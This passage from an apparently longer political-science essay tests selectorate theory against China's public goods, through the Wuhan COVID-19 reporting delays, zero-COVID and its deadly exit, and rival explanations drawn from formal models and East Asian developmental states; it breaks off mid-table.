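Until the mid-1980s, Chinese counties reported infectious diseases by post once a month, and their figures took 30 to 40 days to reach the ministry, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. In 2004 the government introduced an online system through which hospitals could report a case directly to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) in Beijing. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* reports that the system cost 730 million yuan and by 2014 covered 98% of health facilities at county level and above.

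That is little more than half a yuan per person, cheap enough to be compatible with a small coalition. The system also seemed to work. In spring 2019, the head of China CDC, Gao Fu, said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again, as the political scientist Dali Yang recalls in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). That July, health officials rehearsed their response to an imported coronavirus.

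### What officials knew in Wuhan

Gao learned of the outbreak in Wuhan from social media late on 30 December 2019. By then several hospitals had reported unexplained pneumonia to local disease-control centres, but not through the national system. *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (Oxford University Press, 2024), which is based on Yang's research, lets readers compare what doctors and officials knew with what the public heard.

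| Date | Known to doctors or officials | Told to the public |
|---|---|---|
| 27–31 December | A laboratory had found a new coronavirus. A doctor had reported seven cases, including a family with no link to the Huanan seafood market. | There were 27 cases of viral pneumonia. |
| 3–5 January | A Wuhan hospital had found another infected family with no link to the market. A Shanghai laboratory had sequenced the virus and warned the National Health Commission. | There were 59 cases and "no clear evidence" of spread between people. |
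| 14–15 January | The commission had told provincial officials to prepare for a pandemic. China CDC had moved to its highest alert level. | The risk of sustained spread between people was low. |
| 20 January | Experts had learned that 14 medical workers had caught the virus. | The virus was spreading between people. |

Some of the delay resulted from an honest mistake. Because most early patients had a connection to the market, investigators made exposure to it part of the definition of a case. Patients without that exposure, who could have proved that the virus spread between people, therefore did not count as cases. In the interview *Dali Yang* (Peaple, 2024), Yang explains that some experts feared a broader definition would require too many tests in the middle of the flu season.

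Officials also suppressed information deliberately. On 1 January, Wuhan police announced that they had punished eight people for spreading rumours, and national television broadcast the news the next day. On 9 January, a hospital entered two cases in the reporting system, but they disappeared. *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* (Yanzhong Huang, 2020) cites a report that provincial health officials deleted them. On 12 January, Hubei province ruled that hospitals could report a new case only after city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved. Wuhan and Hubei held their annual political meetings from 6 to 17 January, when officials particularly wanted to avoid bad news.

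*China didn't warn public of likely coronavirus pandemic for 6 key days* (Associated Press, 2020) cites internal bulletins showing that China CDC registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January. The bulletins do not show whether local officials failed to report cases or national officials failed to record them. After a patient in Thailand finally alarmed Beijing, the head of the National Health Commission held a confidential teleconference with provincial officials on 14 January. The commission then sent out 63 pages of instructions that were not to be published. Xi made his first public statement six days after the teleconference, by which time more than 3,000 people had caught the virus.

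Ray Yip, a former head of the American CDC's office in China, told the Associated Press that the six-day delay was not unreasonable, because the government was already acting in private. A false alarm would also have damaged its credibility. But secret preparations could not get the public to wear masks or stay at home, and about 40,000 families attended a banquet in Wuhan on 18 January. One model suggests that acting a week earlier would have cut cases by up to two-thirds, and another suggests that acting two weeks earlier would have cut them by 86%. Many governments, including elected ones, wasted more than six days after 20 January, but their citizens at least had access to the warning.

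Wuhan's mayor said he could release information only with authorisation from higher authorities. The party dismissed its secretaries in Wuhan and Hubei but no senior national official, although the central government had kept its own warning secret. During SARS in 2003, a national minister had lost his job.

The delay between the first medical alarm and decisive action had fallen from about four months during SARS to about three weeks, but that was still too long for a virus that people could pass on before they felt ill.

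### How zero-COVID worked

China locked down Wuhan for 76 days from 23 January 2020. It then aimed to end every outbreak before it spread. Most foreigners could not enter the country, and returning citizens spent weeks in quarantine. A phone app gave each person a colour code that determined whether they could enter shops, trains and offices. When a case appeared, officials traced the patient's contacts and sent them to quarantine centres, locked down the neighbourhood or the city, and tested everyone in it. Laboratories often mixed samples from ten people and retested them individually only if the mixture was positive, which let Qingdao test about ten million people in five days in October 2020.

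For two years the policy worked well. Officials recorded only two deaths from COVID-19 between June 2020 and February 2022, and most people outside the affected areas lived fairly normally. China was the only large economy to grow in 2020. By the end of November 2022 its official death toll was about 5,200, or four per million people. The confirmed toll was about 3,200 per million in the United States, 1,900 in Germany, 590 in South Korea and 400 in Japan. At the American rate, about 4.5 million people would have died in China, and at the South Korean rate about 830,000. China's official count was surely too low, especially for Wuhan, but by far too little to explain these gaps.

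Huang, Li and Yin (2023), in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a different method, estimating deaths from how often people searched online for words about mourning and funerals. They calculated that about 1.48 million fewer people died from all causes between January 2020 and November 2022 than would have been normal before the pandemic. Masks and distancing could have reduced deaths from other infections, but the figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics, which show about 10 million deaths in both 2019 and 2020 and 10.1 million in 2021. Deaths would have risen somewhat anyway as the population aged, so there may still have been a smaller shortfall.

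### Costs and protests

The Omicron variant spread faster than contacts could be traced. In spring 2022 Shanghai confined most of its 25 million residents to their homes for about two months, and some ran short of food or could not get medical care. Many large cities then required a negative test every two or three days. Guangdong alone spent about 71 billion yuan on epidemic control in 2022, nearly a hundred times what the national reporting system had cost. China's economy grew by 3% that year, below the target of about 5.5%, and unemployment among young people in cities reached almost 20%.

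On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, a city in the far west where many residents had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed the restrictions had stopped the victims from escaping, but officials denied it. Protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper to represent what they could not say. A few in Shanghai called for Xi to resign.

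Less than two weeks later, on 7 December, the government abandoned the core of the policy. The protests probably affected the timing, but they can't be the whole explanation. Beijing had already shortened quarantines on 11 November, local governments were running out of money, and Omicron was spreading despite the lockdowns.

### An exit without preparation

Zero-COVID had given China time to vaccinate the people most likely to die, but the country used that time poorly. At the end of November, only 66% of people over 80 had received two doses, leaving some 12 million without full vaccination, and only 40% had received a booster. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID policy* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two doses of CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine, reduced the risk of death in this age group by about 55%. The government never approved foreign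 mRNA vaccines for ordinary Chinese citizens.

The Chinese government had warning of how deadly Omicron could be before it ended zero-COVID. In early 2022, Omicron killed about 9,000 people in Hong Kong, most of them old and not fully vaccinated. That May, researchers projected that an uncontrolled wave would kill 1.55 million people in mainland China. The government still lifted the restrictions in winter, with almost no notice and too little fever medicine in pharmacies. About nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks.

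China CDC reported about 81,000 deaths from COVID-19 between 9 December and 30 January, but it counted only deaths in hospital. Researchers have instead estimated excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes beyond the number expected in normal times. Fung and colleagues found four peer-reviewed national estimates.

| Evidence | Period and population | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Online searches about mourning and funerals | December–February, everyone | 713,000 |
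| Obituaries from academic institutions | December–January, city residents | 917,000 |
| Survey about deaths in the family | December–January, everyone | 1.35 million |
| University obituaries and online searches | December–January, people aged 30 and over | 1.87 million |

None of these methods is very reliable. Academics live longer and get better care than most Chinese people, and a frightened public may search for funeral homes more often even if deaths do not rise. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) gives the highest estimate, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 4.4 million deaths. The two studies with the best data used death registers, but only for small parts of Shanghai. One district recorded 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal.

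China's official totals for deaths from all causes provide a rough check. They rose from 10.1 million in 2021 to 10.4 million in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2023. That is about 1.2 million more deaths over two years than if the annual total had stayed at its 2021 level, though ageing explains part of the increase. If the totals are complete, the lower half of the range is more likely, but even those estimates are roughly ten times the hospital count.

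The four estimates range from 500 to 1,300 deaths per million people. By the end of February 2023, the confirmed toll was about 3,350 per million in the United States and 660 in South Korea, though both counts miss some deaths. Even with a disastrous exit from zero-COVID, China probably lost far fewer people for its size than the United States did. It may have done no better than South Korea, which never locked down a whole city and vaccinated nearly all of its older people before letting the virus spread.

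### Why Beijing kept the policy so long

Zero-COVID in 2020 and 2021 looks like a public good that the state supplied to the whole population. It protected villagers with no influence over who leads China, at great expense to local governments and businesses. Testing companies made large profits, but Xi could have enriched them far more cheaply. The policy is therefore better evidence against selectorate theory than the reporting system, which cost very little.

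Concern for the public explains the policy in 2022 less well. A government that mainly wanted to prevent deaths would have made vaccinating the over-80s its priority, since a few injections cost much less than months of testing. Xi's prestige is part of the explanation, because he had taken personal credit for the campaign against the virus, and state media presented China's low death toll as proof that its political system was better than the West's. Using foreign vaccines or planning a retreat would have weakened that claim. The policy ended about six weeks after the party congress that gave Xi his third term. But if prestige had been his only concern, he should have prepared the exit carefully, because a million deaths would damage his prestige too.

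The lack of preparation makes more sense if officials could not safely question the policy. In May 2022 the Standing Committee told the party to fight against anyone who doubted it. Censors removed posts about the WHO director-general's statement that the policy was unsustainable. Officials regularly lost their jobs when an outbreak spread, but rarely for locking people up unnecessarily. Huang's chapter describes the same incentive during SARS, when local officials found it safer to be overzealous than to seem soft. In *Wuhan*, a review of Yang's book on the outbreak, Ran calls the result "over-implementation" and considers it typical of Xi's rule. Planning openly for the end of zero-COVID was therefore risky for any ministry.

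Fear helps to explain both the late warning in January 2020, when it kept officials from reporting bad news to their superiors, and the badly handled exit from zero-COVID in 2022, when it discouraged them from arguing for a change of course. As in 1959, officials who were easy to replace had good reason to hide problems from the leader, though the consequences were much smaller relative to the population.

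### Reporting law since 2025

Health officials published a draft revision of the infectious diseases law in October 2020, but the legislature did not pass it until April 2025. Yang attributes much of the delay to zero-COVID, which the leadership wanted to celebrate rather than examine for early mistakes. The new law took effect in September 2025. According to NPC Observer's *April 2025* (2025), it gives the online reporting system a firmer legal basis and sets a two-hour deadline for reporting the most dangerous diseases. Officials also no longer have to identify a disease's cause before taking the strictest control measures against it.

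A separate law on public health emergencies followed in November 2025. It also requires hospitals to report within two hours and, according to Asia Insurance Review, exempts people from legal liability for mistaken reports. Under rules from December 2025, health authorities monitor visits to fever clinics and online sales of medicines, which could reveal an outbreak even if doctors don't report it. In February 2026 the government added rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak.

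China has made less progress in sharing information with other countries. The WHO (2025) reported in June that China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the city's laboratories. China's health commission rejected part of the expert report behind this statement and said it contained no new evidence, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (*China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins*, 2025).

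Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better than it handled Wuhan, but he is less confident about the first few weeks. The laws forbid officials to conceal cases or interfere with reports, but local governments keep much of their authority over disease control, and reporting bad news can still damage an official's career. In January 2020, Hubei's officials chose not to use a reporting system that was fast and nearly universal.

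## Explanations that keep the theory: tax revenue, revolt and a large selectorate

The case against selectorate theory also needs premise 5, that nothing in the theory explains the public goods China provided. But the theory gives rulers with few supporters some reasons to spend on the public, and economists building on it have suggested others. These explanations predict different public goods, so China's record can help us choose between them.

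### Money the leader can spend freely

In the fixed-revenue example with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, the leader keeps 73% of revenue as discretionary resources. Her supporters stay loyal whether she spends it on palaces or village clinics. Perhaps China's leaders built railways and reduced poverty simply because they wanted to.

This permits China's public goods but does not predict them, since it would fit a ruler who built nothing just as well. Spending discretionary resources on villagers would also make a leader less secure under the theory, because Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use those resources as a measure of her chances of survival.

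The explanation does have one testable consequence. If rulers with small coalitions can follow their own tastes, their results should vary more than those of democratic leaders. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) found that very good and very bad growth were both more common in autocracies, and that health and schooling also varied more. It also cites a finding by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken that growth changed significantly when an autocrat left office unexpectedly, but less clearly when a democratic leader did. The change of course after Mao's death fits this pattern. But Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi had different priorities, and China kept building under all of them, so one leader's taste can't be the whole explanation.

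### Public goods that bring in taxes

A more specific explanation is that public goods raise tax revenue, because healthy, educated workers with good roads produce more. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's full model, each of *N* people produces φ(*g*), which rises with the quantity of public goods, *g*, and pays a share *r* of it in tax. One more unit of public goods costs *p* but brings in N·r·φ′(g), where φ′(g) is the extra output per person. Its effective price is therefore

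p − N·r·φ′(g).

If taxes return 90 of every 100 the leader spends on public goods, their effective price falls from 100 to 10. The leader with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 then raises her net spending on public goods from 0.7% of her original revenue to about 8%. The quantity rises about 120-fold, because she spends twelve times as much and each unit costs a tenth as much.

Her budget would look even more generous than that. If her original revenue is 1,000, she spends 813 on 8.1 units and gets 732 of it back as tax. An outsider would see a government that spends 47% of its total revenue on public goods, although it depends on ten people and the goods cost it only 81 after the added tax.

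A constant lower price is an approximation, because the first road to a town usually adds more output than the fifth. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example includes these diminishing returns. It has a population (N) of 10,000, a tax rate (r) of one half, a price (p) of 200 per unit of public goods, and output per person of √g, where g is the number of units provided. Up to g = (Nr/2p)², or about 156 units, each further unit brings in more tax than it costs, so even a ruler who needed almost nobody's support would provide that much. A ruler with 39 supporters provides 233 units, and one with 662 provides 465.

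China's huge population strengthens this motive only for goods that cost the same however many people use them, such as crop research. Schools and clinics cost more when they serve more people, which cancels the advantage of a large population.

The need for tax revenue can explain basic schooling, vaccination, irrigation and many roads. At the Carnegie Council, Bueno de Mesquita said that many dictators, unlike those with plenty of oil, need people with a basic education who can work and produce revenue. This may also explain why China provided more public goods after 1978 with the same coalition. A road adds more output when farmers can sell their crops, so Deng's reforms raised φ′(g) and made public goods cheaper for the state. But Mao needed revenue too, and the theory does not explain why he rejected such reforms.

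High-speed rail is harder to explain by tax revenue. The World Bank estimated its economic return at 8% a year, but part of that is travellers' saved time, which the state cannot tax. Even if the state collected a quarter of the return, it would get back only 2 yuan a year for every 100 it spent. At an interest rate of 4%, that income is worth 50 yuan today, so the effective price falls by half. In the example with ten supporters, halving the price raises public goods only from 0.7% of revenue to 1.4%. This calculation leaves out what local governments earned from higher land prices, but it suggests that ordinary tax revenue was not enough reason to build the network.

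The tax revenue explanation fails for rural pensions. Paying a 70-year-old farmer 220 yuan a month adds very little taxable output, and the party-state had already stopped taxing farming when it introduced the scheme.

### Buying off a revolt

Pensions make more sense as a way to prevent unrest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith add to their model a revolutionary who appeals to people outside the coalition. Public goods make them more content, but some also help them to rebel. The article calls the goods that help rebellion "core public goods" and lists free assembly, a free press, free speech and transparent government. A leader under threat can therefore either provide more public goods to satisfy people or provide less to stop them from organising. In the example with 10,000 people, her best choice depends on the size of her coalition.

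| Coalition | Situation without a special response | Leader's best response |
|---|---|---|
| Under 39 | People are unhappy but cannot organise | None needed |
| 39 to 494 | People would revolt | Cut public goods to 233 units |
| 494 to 662 | People would revolt | Raise public goods to 465 units |
| Over 662 | People are fairly content | None needed |

A coalition as small as China's falls in one of the first two rows, where the leader has no reason to provide more public goods. Different numbers would move the boundaries between rows, but the example does not support the idea that fear of revolt leads a regime with a small coalition to provide more of them.

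The article nevertheless predicts that rulers without oil or foreign aid will respond to revolutionary pressure by providing more public goods and democratising. Such rulers depend on taxes, so they lose revenue if they cut the public goods that keep people productive. China imports most of its oil and receives almost no aid, so the prediction should apply to it. But the government in the numerical example also gets little more than 1% of its revenue from non-tax sources, and its leader still prefers to cut public goods if her coalition is small.

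To test the prediction, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith built an index of core public goods for 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. It combined civil liberties, the number of radios, the number of general strikes and whether the government reported its tax revenue. They counted a leader as under threat if unrest, measured by events such as riots and demonstrations, had increased over five years. For threatened leaders with the smallest coalitions, extra oil income or aid worth 10% of GDP lowered the index by about a fifth of a standard deviation five years later. The extra money had no effect where coalitions were largest. In a second test, on 134 countries between 1962 and 1999, the same amount of oil income shrank small coalitions by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

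These results are only weak evidence that revolt is the cause. When threats were falling, oil and aid together had no clear effect, as the theory predicts. But the estimated effect of oil alone was larger than when threats were rising. Threatened rulers with smaller coalitions were also more likely to cut core public goods, which again suggests that a regime like China's should have provided less.

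The tests also provide little evidence about clinics or pensions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith note that health measures did not depend on oil and aid in the same way. China expanded health care and pensions while it kept the press and public assembly under tight control, and it did not democratise. Their model has only one public good, so it cannot represent a ruler who expands some public goods while restricting others.

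The model can explain why North Korea's rulers did not respond as China's did. They provide so few public goods that people cannot organise, so they have no need to make concessions. China's rulers may have lost that protection when they educated workers and connected them by road and telephone. This is plausible, but it relies on the tax motive to explain why China provided education, roads and telephones.

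### A forecast that failed

Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 forecast that China would loosen under its next leader is a useful test because he announced it in advance. He reasoned that a new leader does not yet know where the money is, so his supporters doubt that he can keep paying them and look for someone else. He added that renewed tightening might follow.

The allowance for later tightening makes Xi's first years the real test, and China tightened almost at once. In April 2013, five months after he took over, the party circulated an internal directive, known as Document No. 9, that warned officials against constitutional democracy, independent civil society and a free press. The theory had done better on Egypt. By Bueno de Mesquita's account, he and Smith used it in May 2010 to predict that Hosni Mubarak would be gone within a year, and Mubarak fell the following February.

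Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2022 article suggests an explanation for the failure. Xi took office soon after the party had expelled Bo Xilai, an ambitious Politburo member, so he may have feared insiders more than the masses, in which case the theory predicts purges instead of loosening. But this reasoning could explain either loosening or tightening after the fact. A fair test would estimate the threats from insiders and the masses beforehand, as the article does statistically for many countries, using leaders' health and experience, the economy and existing institutions.

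### A hundred million party members

Another suggestion is that the Communist Party's huge membership pushes its leaders towards public goods, but in the model a large selectorate reduces them, because supporters who are easy to replace stay loyal for less. Beyond a certain point, the selectorate's size hardly matters. With ten supporters and a price of 100, enlarging it from 1,000 people to 100 million cuts public goods only from 0.67% of revenue to 0.65%, because even among 1,000 people a defector has just a one-in-a-hundred chance of keeping his place.

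Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "selectorate". Besley and Kudamatsu use it for the insiders a leader depends on to stay in power, as do Gilli and Li (2019) in *Selectorate's information and dictator's accountability*. The original theory calls these people the winning coalition. A larger winning coalition does favour public goods, but anyone who makes that argument about China is disputing premise 2, not premise 5. Gilli and Li (2013), however, find in *A Model of Chinese Central Government* that an intermediate size works best, because the leader can capture a very small group and a very large one weakens his incentives.

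People who credit the party's size may instead mean that wide recruitment gives it more talent to choose from. That could well improve government, but talent has no role in selectorate theory, which assumes that leaders choose supporters by personal preference. Leaders might also learn what villagers want through a broad membership, but ordinary members cannot remove a leader who ignores them. Bueno de Mesquita made a similar point about immigration to the United States, where a larger selectorate improves policy only because it also raises the number of votes a winner needs.

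### When insiders can dismiss a bad leader

Besley and Kudamatsu argue that autocracies work well when insiders can remove a bad leader without losing power themselves. Their model has a ruling group and an opposition group. The leader, who comes from the ruling group, makes one policy decision that affects everyone. A good policy is worth Δ to each person, while a bad one may bring a corrupt leader a larger private gain. He also divides some revenue between the groups and always favours his own group.

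The ruling group's insiders see the results and decide whether to dismiss him. If they do, they keep power with probability Γ, and the replacement is honest with probability π. Let τ be what they lose if the opposition takes over. They dismiss a leader who has performed badly if

(1 − Γ)τ < πΔ.

The left side is the insiders' expected loss from risking their own power, and the right side is their expected gain from a better leader. Suppose a replacement has a 20% chance of being honest, and the insiders gain 10 from good policy and lose 50 if they lose power. They will dismiss a bad leader only if their risk of losing power is below 4%. If the risk is higher, a corrupt leader can do as he likes because he knows they will keep him, but if it is lower, he will often choose good policy to save his job.

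This model shares terms with selectorate theory but differs from it substantially. Under selectorate theory's loyalty norm, a supporter tolerates a bad leader because he might lose his own place under the next one. Besley and Kudamatsu's insiders don't have this fear, because they keep their privileges as long as anyone from their group rules. The model also assumes that the leader cannot easily repress or bribe them. Bribery costs more when there are more insiders, so a large "selectorate" might help in this way too.

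To find successful autocracies, Besley and Kudamatsu used the Polity database to identify periods of at least five years in which a country's political institutions stayed the same. An autocracy counted as successful if it ranked in the top fifth of all regimes, including democracies, on economic growth, life expectancy or primary school enrolment, with the last two adjusted for income. It earned one point for each top-fifth ranking and another if the result passed further checks. A score of four put it in the core group, which included Franco's Spain, military Brazil, Communist Cuba and China after 1976.

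| | China, 1969–1976 | China, 1976–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 4.0% a year | 7.9% a year |
| Life expectancy above the level expected for its income | 13.9 years | 12.4 years |
| Primary enrolment above the level expected for its income | 38 points | 31 points |

China under Mao made all three lists but scored only three points, because it failed the further checks. Relative to its income, China had even better health and schooling under Mao than under his successors, although nobody could dismiss him. The ability to remove leaders may therefore help explain China's growth, but it does not explain the public goods that China already had under Mao.

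The evidence from other countries has the same limitation. Successful autocracies had a 13% chance of changing leaders each year, compared with 7% for unsuccessful ones and 26% for democracies. More frequent changes were associated with a higher chance of rapid growth, but not with better health or schooling. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest that insiders care less about public health and schooling because they can pay for their own. They also warn that turnover and performance affect each other, so the correlation does not show which causes which.

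Besley and Kudamatsu argue that the Politburo disciplined China's leaders. Hua Guofeng, Mao's successor, lost power to Deng after trying to continue Mao's policies, and Jiang reportedly tried to stay on as General Secretary in 2002 but failed. Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang are weaker examples, because both lost their posts partly for tolerating student protests, which is hard to count as a failure to serve the public. Besley and Kudamatsu concede that they can't tell whether the Politburo ever disciplined Deng.

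They also looked at what happened when leaders died in office, because a ruling group that keeps power afterwards probably did not depend on one man. The Chinese party survived Deng's death in 1997, but it had also survived Mao's. By that test, the party's hold on power was secure even under Mao, and he was probably safe because he could destroy any colleague who opposed him.

Xi's third term makes this problem relevant again. In Besley and Kudamatsu's account, Romania's Communist regime was successful until Nicolae Ceaușescu made his wife second in the party and promoted his son as heir, after which no colleague could stop his disastrous policies. Xi has not gone that far, but he has stayed on, which Jiang failed to do, and his allies make up the leadership. If the model is right, bad economic policies should now last longer. The late exit from zero-COVID is consistent with that prediction,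 although the policy ended only weeks after Xi's third term began.

Gilli and Li's 2019 article adds that a leader's incentive to behave well can fade. A corrupt leader behaves well so that insiders will think he is honest, and once they know him he has no reason to pretend. Mubarak and Robert Mugabe, for example, both began with popular reforms and became much worse. *Accountability in One-Party Government* (Gilli and Li 2014) argues that the success of China's reforms depended on two threats, removal by insiders and revolt by citizens. A General Secretary who no longer fears removal by his colleagues would then have only revolt to fear.

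### Village elections

China has also tested wider accountability in its villages. From the 1980s it let villagers elect the committees that run local affairs, although each village kept a party secretary. Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China*, followed the results over almost four decades. Villages introduced elections in different years, so the researchers could separate the effect of elections from nationwide changes.

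Village elections strengthened popular policies and weakened unpopular ones. Elected officials spent more on roads and irrigation, took less land from villagers and enforced the one-child policy less strictly, according to *Why Did China Experiment with and then Abandon Village Elections?*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford. An earlier version of the study, *Elections in China* (2012), covered more than 200 villages and found that income inequality also fell moderately and corruption probably declined.

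The village elections are better evidence for selectorate theory than most comparisons between countries, because every village had the same party and national leadership. When local officials had to satisfy more people, they provided more public goods. China might therefore have provided even more with a larger national coalition, although it already did well for an autocracy. But villagers paid for the extra spending measured in the 2012 version. The elections made them more willing or able to fund shared projects, which is different from making a ruler give up money for them.

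Village elections also do not explain why Beijing later paid for rural pensions and medical schemes, since villagers gained no say over the national leadership. Martinez-Bravo and colleagues argue that the state allowed elections because it lacked the capacity to supervise village officials itself. As regional governments grew richer, they took back control, even though elected officials had provided more of what villagers wanted. Remote villages, which are harder to supervise, lost less of their autonomy.

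## The East Asian developmental states and the make-up of ruling coalitions

Under authoritarian rule, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore each had a small ruling circle that provided for the whole population, much as China's did later. Political scientists call them developmental states, meaning states that direct investment towards rapid industrial growth. Their record suggests that China is not an outlier, and that selectorate theory may be wrong about rulers with few supporters in general.

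### What the small coalitions provided

South Korea and Taiwan began with land reform, limiting landlords to about three hectares and selling the rest of their land to tenants. Taiwan raised compulsory schooling from six years to nine in 1968, and Singapore built public flats on a large scale. The figures below are approximate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Farmland worked by tenants, South Korea | 65% (1945) | 8% (1951) |
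| Farmland worked by tenants, Taiwan | Over 40% (1948) | 17% (1953) |
| Secondary school enrolment, South Korea | 35% (1965) | 88% (1987) |
| Residents in public housing, Singapore | 9% (1960) | 81% (1985) |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births, Singapore | 35 (1960) | 12 (1980) |

Health insurance fits selectorate theory better, because South Korea and Taiwan made coverage universal when their leaders began to need far more supporters. South Korea required large firms to provide it in 1977 but covered the whole population only in 1989, two years after mass protests had forced free presidential elections. Taiwan covered everyone in 1995, as it was becoming a democracy.

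North Korea is the usual contrast. Hanson and Gallagher describe its winning coalition as the ruler's relatives, party elites and military officials, and consider it the closest fit to the theory in the region. Famine killed at least several hundred thousand people there in the 1990s, and life expectancy is now about ten years lower than in the South. Yet North Korea had also carried out land reform and offered free schooling, and its economy kept pace with South Korea's until the 1970s. Its coalition was small throughout, so coalition size alone cannot explain the later decline.

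The 2003 index does no better in comparisons between countries. Gallagher and Hanson point out that, by its scores, the Philippines should have grown considerably faster than South Korea or Taiwan between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly. Singapore is a less certain counterexample. The index gives it a fairly large coalition because it holds elections, although the same party has won all of them since 1959.

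### Gallagher and Hanson's critique

Gallagher and Hanson trace the theory's problem to three assumptions, one of which is that everybody in the selectorate wants the same mix of public and private goods. Under that assumption, a general, a factory owner and a provincial party secretary are interchangeable, and only the size of the coalition matters. Gallagher and Hanson argue that who is in the coalition matters more than how many. South Korea's rulers depended partly on industrialists who wanted to export, and exporters needed educated workers. North Korea's rulers depended on officials in the army and heavy industry, and their attempts at reform continued to protect those officials' interests.

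A small change to the fixed-revenue model shows how much preferences could matter. In the changed version, everyone in the selectorate values a package at a√g + √z, where *a* measures how much they care about public goods. Multiplying *a* by ten has the same effect as dividing the price of public goods by a hundred. In the example with ten supporters, it raises spending on public goods from 0.7% of revenue to 56%. With the original preferences, the leader would need nearly 500 supporters to spend that share.

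The 2003 model also assumes that people outside the selectorate have no power except to work less if taxes are too high. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added the threat of revolt. But their model still bundles welfare with political freedom, the third assumption that Gallagher and Hanson reject. South Korea and Taiwan, like China, expanded welfare while banning demonstrations. Hanson and Gallagher add that counting political rights as a public good makes the theory partly circular, because it then predicts rights in countries where many people already help to choose the leader.

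Bueno de Mesquita himself argued, in a 2005 article with George Downs, that autocrats can supply schools and infrastructure while withholding goods that help opponents to organise, such as a free press. According to Gallagher and Hanson, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs explained China's success without mentioning its winning coalition.

China used both payments and repression to deal with laid-off workers. Between 1997 and 2001, state firms dismissed more than 30 million people. Officials often gave strikers their unpaid wages and pensions but arrested the organisers, while the government expanded unemployment insurance and a minimum-income scheme. Party cells, the official trade union and neighbourhood committees helped with both the payments and the repression. Gallagher and Hanson suggest that few autocracies have institutions capable of doing both. But North Korea also has party cells and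 neighbourhood committees, so having the institutions does not determine how rulers use them.

### Can preferences be known beforehand?

The argument about preferences is hard to refute, because some value of *a* will fit almost any country. To explain a policy, we need to know what the coalition wanted before adopting it. Hanson and Gallagher acknowledge that they assumed, rather than measured, who belonged to each selectorate. They also classify regimes as socialist or capitalist partly by how much of the economy the state owns and how open the economy is to trade. China changes category in 1978 because its policies changed, so the new category cannot explain the new policies.

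The make-up of the ruling coalition may explain why reforms survived, as in Shirk's account of China, but the timing also makes it a weaker explanation of why they started. The Communist Party formally opened its membership to private business owners only in the early 2000s, more than two decades after the reforms began. By Gallagher and Hanson's own account, Deng brought reform-minded officials into the Central Committee to support a programme he had already chosen. Vietnam's reformers likewise divided provinces to create more Central Committee seats for their allies, according to research by Edmund Malesky that Gallagher and Hanson cite.

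In *Political Equality, Coalition Formation, and Economic Performance in Autocracies*, Yao (2020) uses landownership to measure political inequality, assuming that unequal landownership reflects unequal political power. This measure does not depend on later policies. Among 39 countries that were autocracies in 1960, those with more unequal landownership that year grew more slowly over the next half-century. Average growth was about 1.9% a year, and it was 0.53 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in inequality.

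In Yao's model, the link comes from the balance of power between groups. If groups can pay each other for support, a ruler can keep two of them in a stable coalition only if his own power exceeds the difference between theirs. For example, a ruler with a power of 10 can govern with groups whose power is 30, 30 and 25. But if one group has a power of 30 and all the others have 3, the strongest group captures the ruler and shares the benefits with no other group.

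This fits South Korea and Taiwan, where landlords had lost most of their power by the mid-1950s. It fits China less well, since Mao's China had no landlords either, yet it went through a famine that was at its worst in 1960. North Korea had also broken up its large estates. Equality may remove an obstacle to providing public goods broadly without giving rulers a reason to provide them.

Ideology is easier to observe in advance, because parties usually announce it before they govern. *All that is left is all that matters*, a study of social spending under authoritarian rule, found that left-wing governments spent more, while coalition size and multiparty elections had no effect. Ideology may therefore help explain why Communist states do well on health, but the rulers of South Korea and Taiwan were fiercely anti-communist.

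A party's organisation may matter too. *Party Origins, Party Infrastructural Strength and Governance Outcomes* compared autocratic ruling parties since the Second World War and found that those with strong local organisations delivered better public goods, especially if they had grown out of social movements. Power-sharing among leaders mattered far less. China's ruling party clearly belongs to this group. But the same organisation sent cadres to seize grain in 1959 and to find poor households in 2014, so its strength cannot explain why its purpose changed.

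Knutsen and colleagues' data could eventually provide a better test, because their experts sort each regime's supporters into 14 social categories. But an expert who knows that a government built village schools may be more likely to list villagers among its supporters.

### Threat, scarcity and unrest

Doner, Ritchie and Slater (2005), in *Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States*, look at rulers' circumstances instead of their supporters' preferences. They argue that small elites build capable states when they face a foreign threat, a shortage of revenue and a risk of unrest at the same time. Such rulers must pay for defence and keep the public content without income from oil or similar exports, so they need a more productive economy. That requires competent planners, educated workers and close contact with firms.

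South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore began with measures such as rural development and schooling, then moved to exports that relied on cheap labour. They later needed to become more competitive, but cutting wages would have risked a backlash, so they turned to more sophisticated products. Doner, Ritchie and Slater argue that Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines never faced comparable pressure and so built weaker institutions.

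China met these conditions only in part, and less so as its public goods expanded.

| Condition | Around 1978 | 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|
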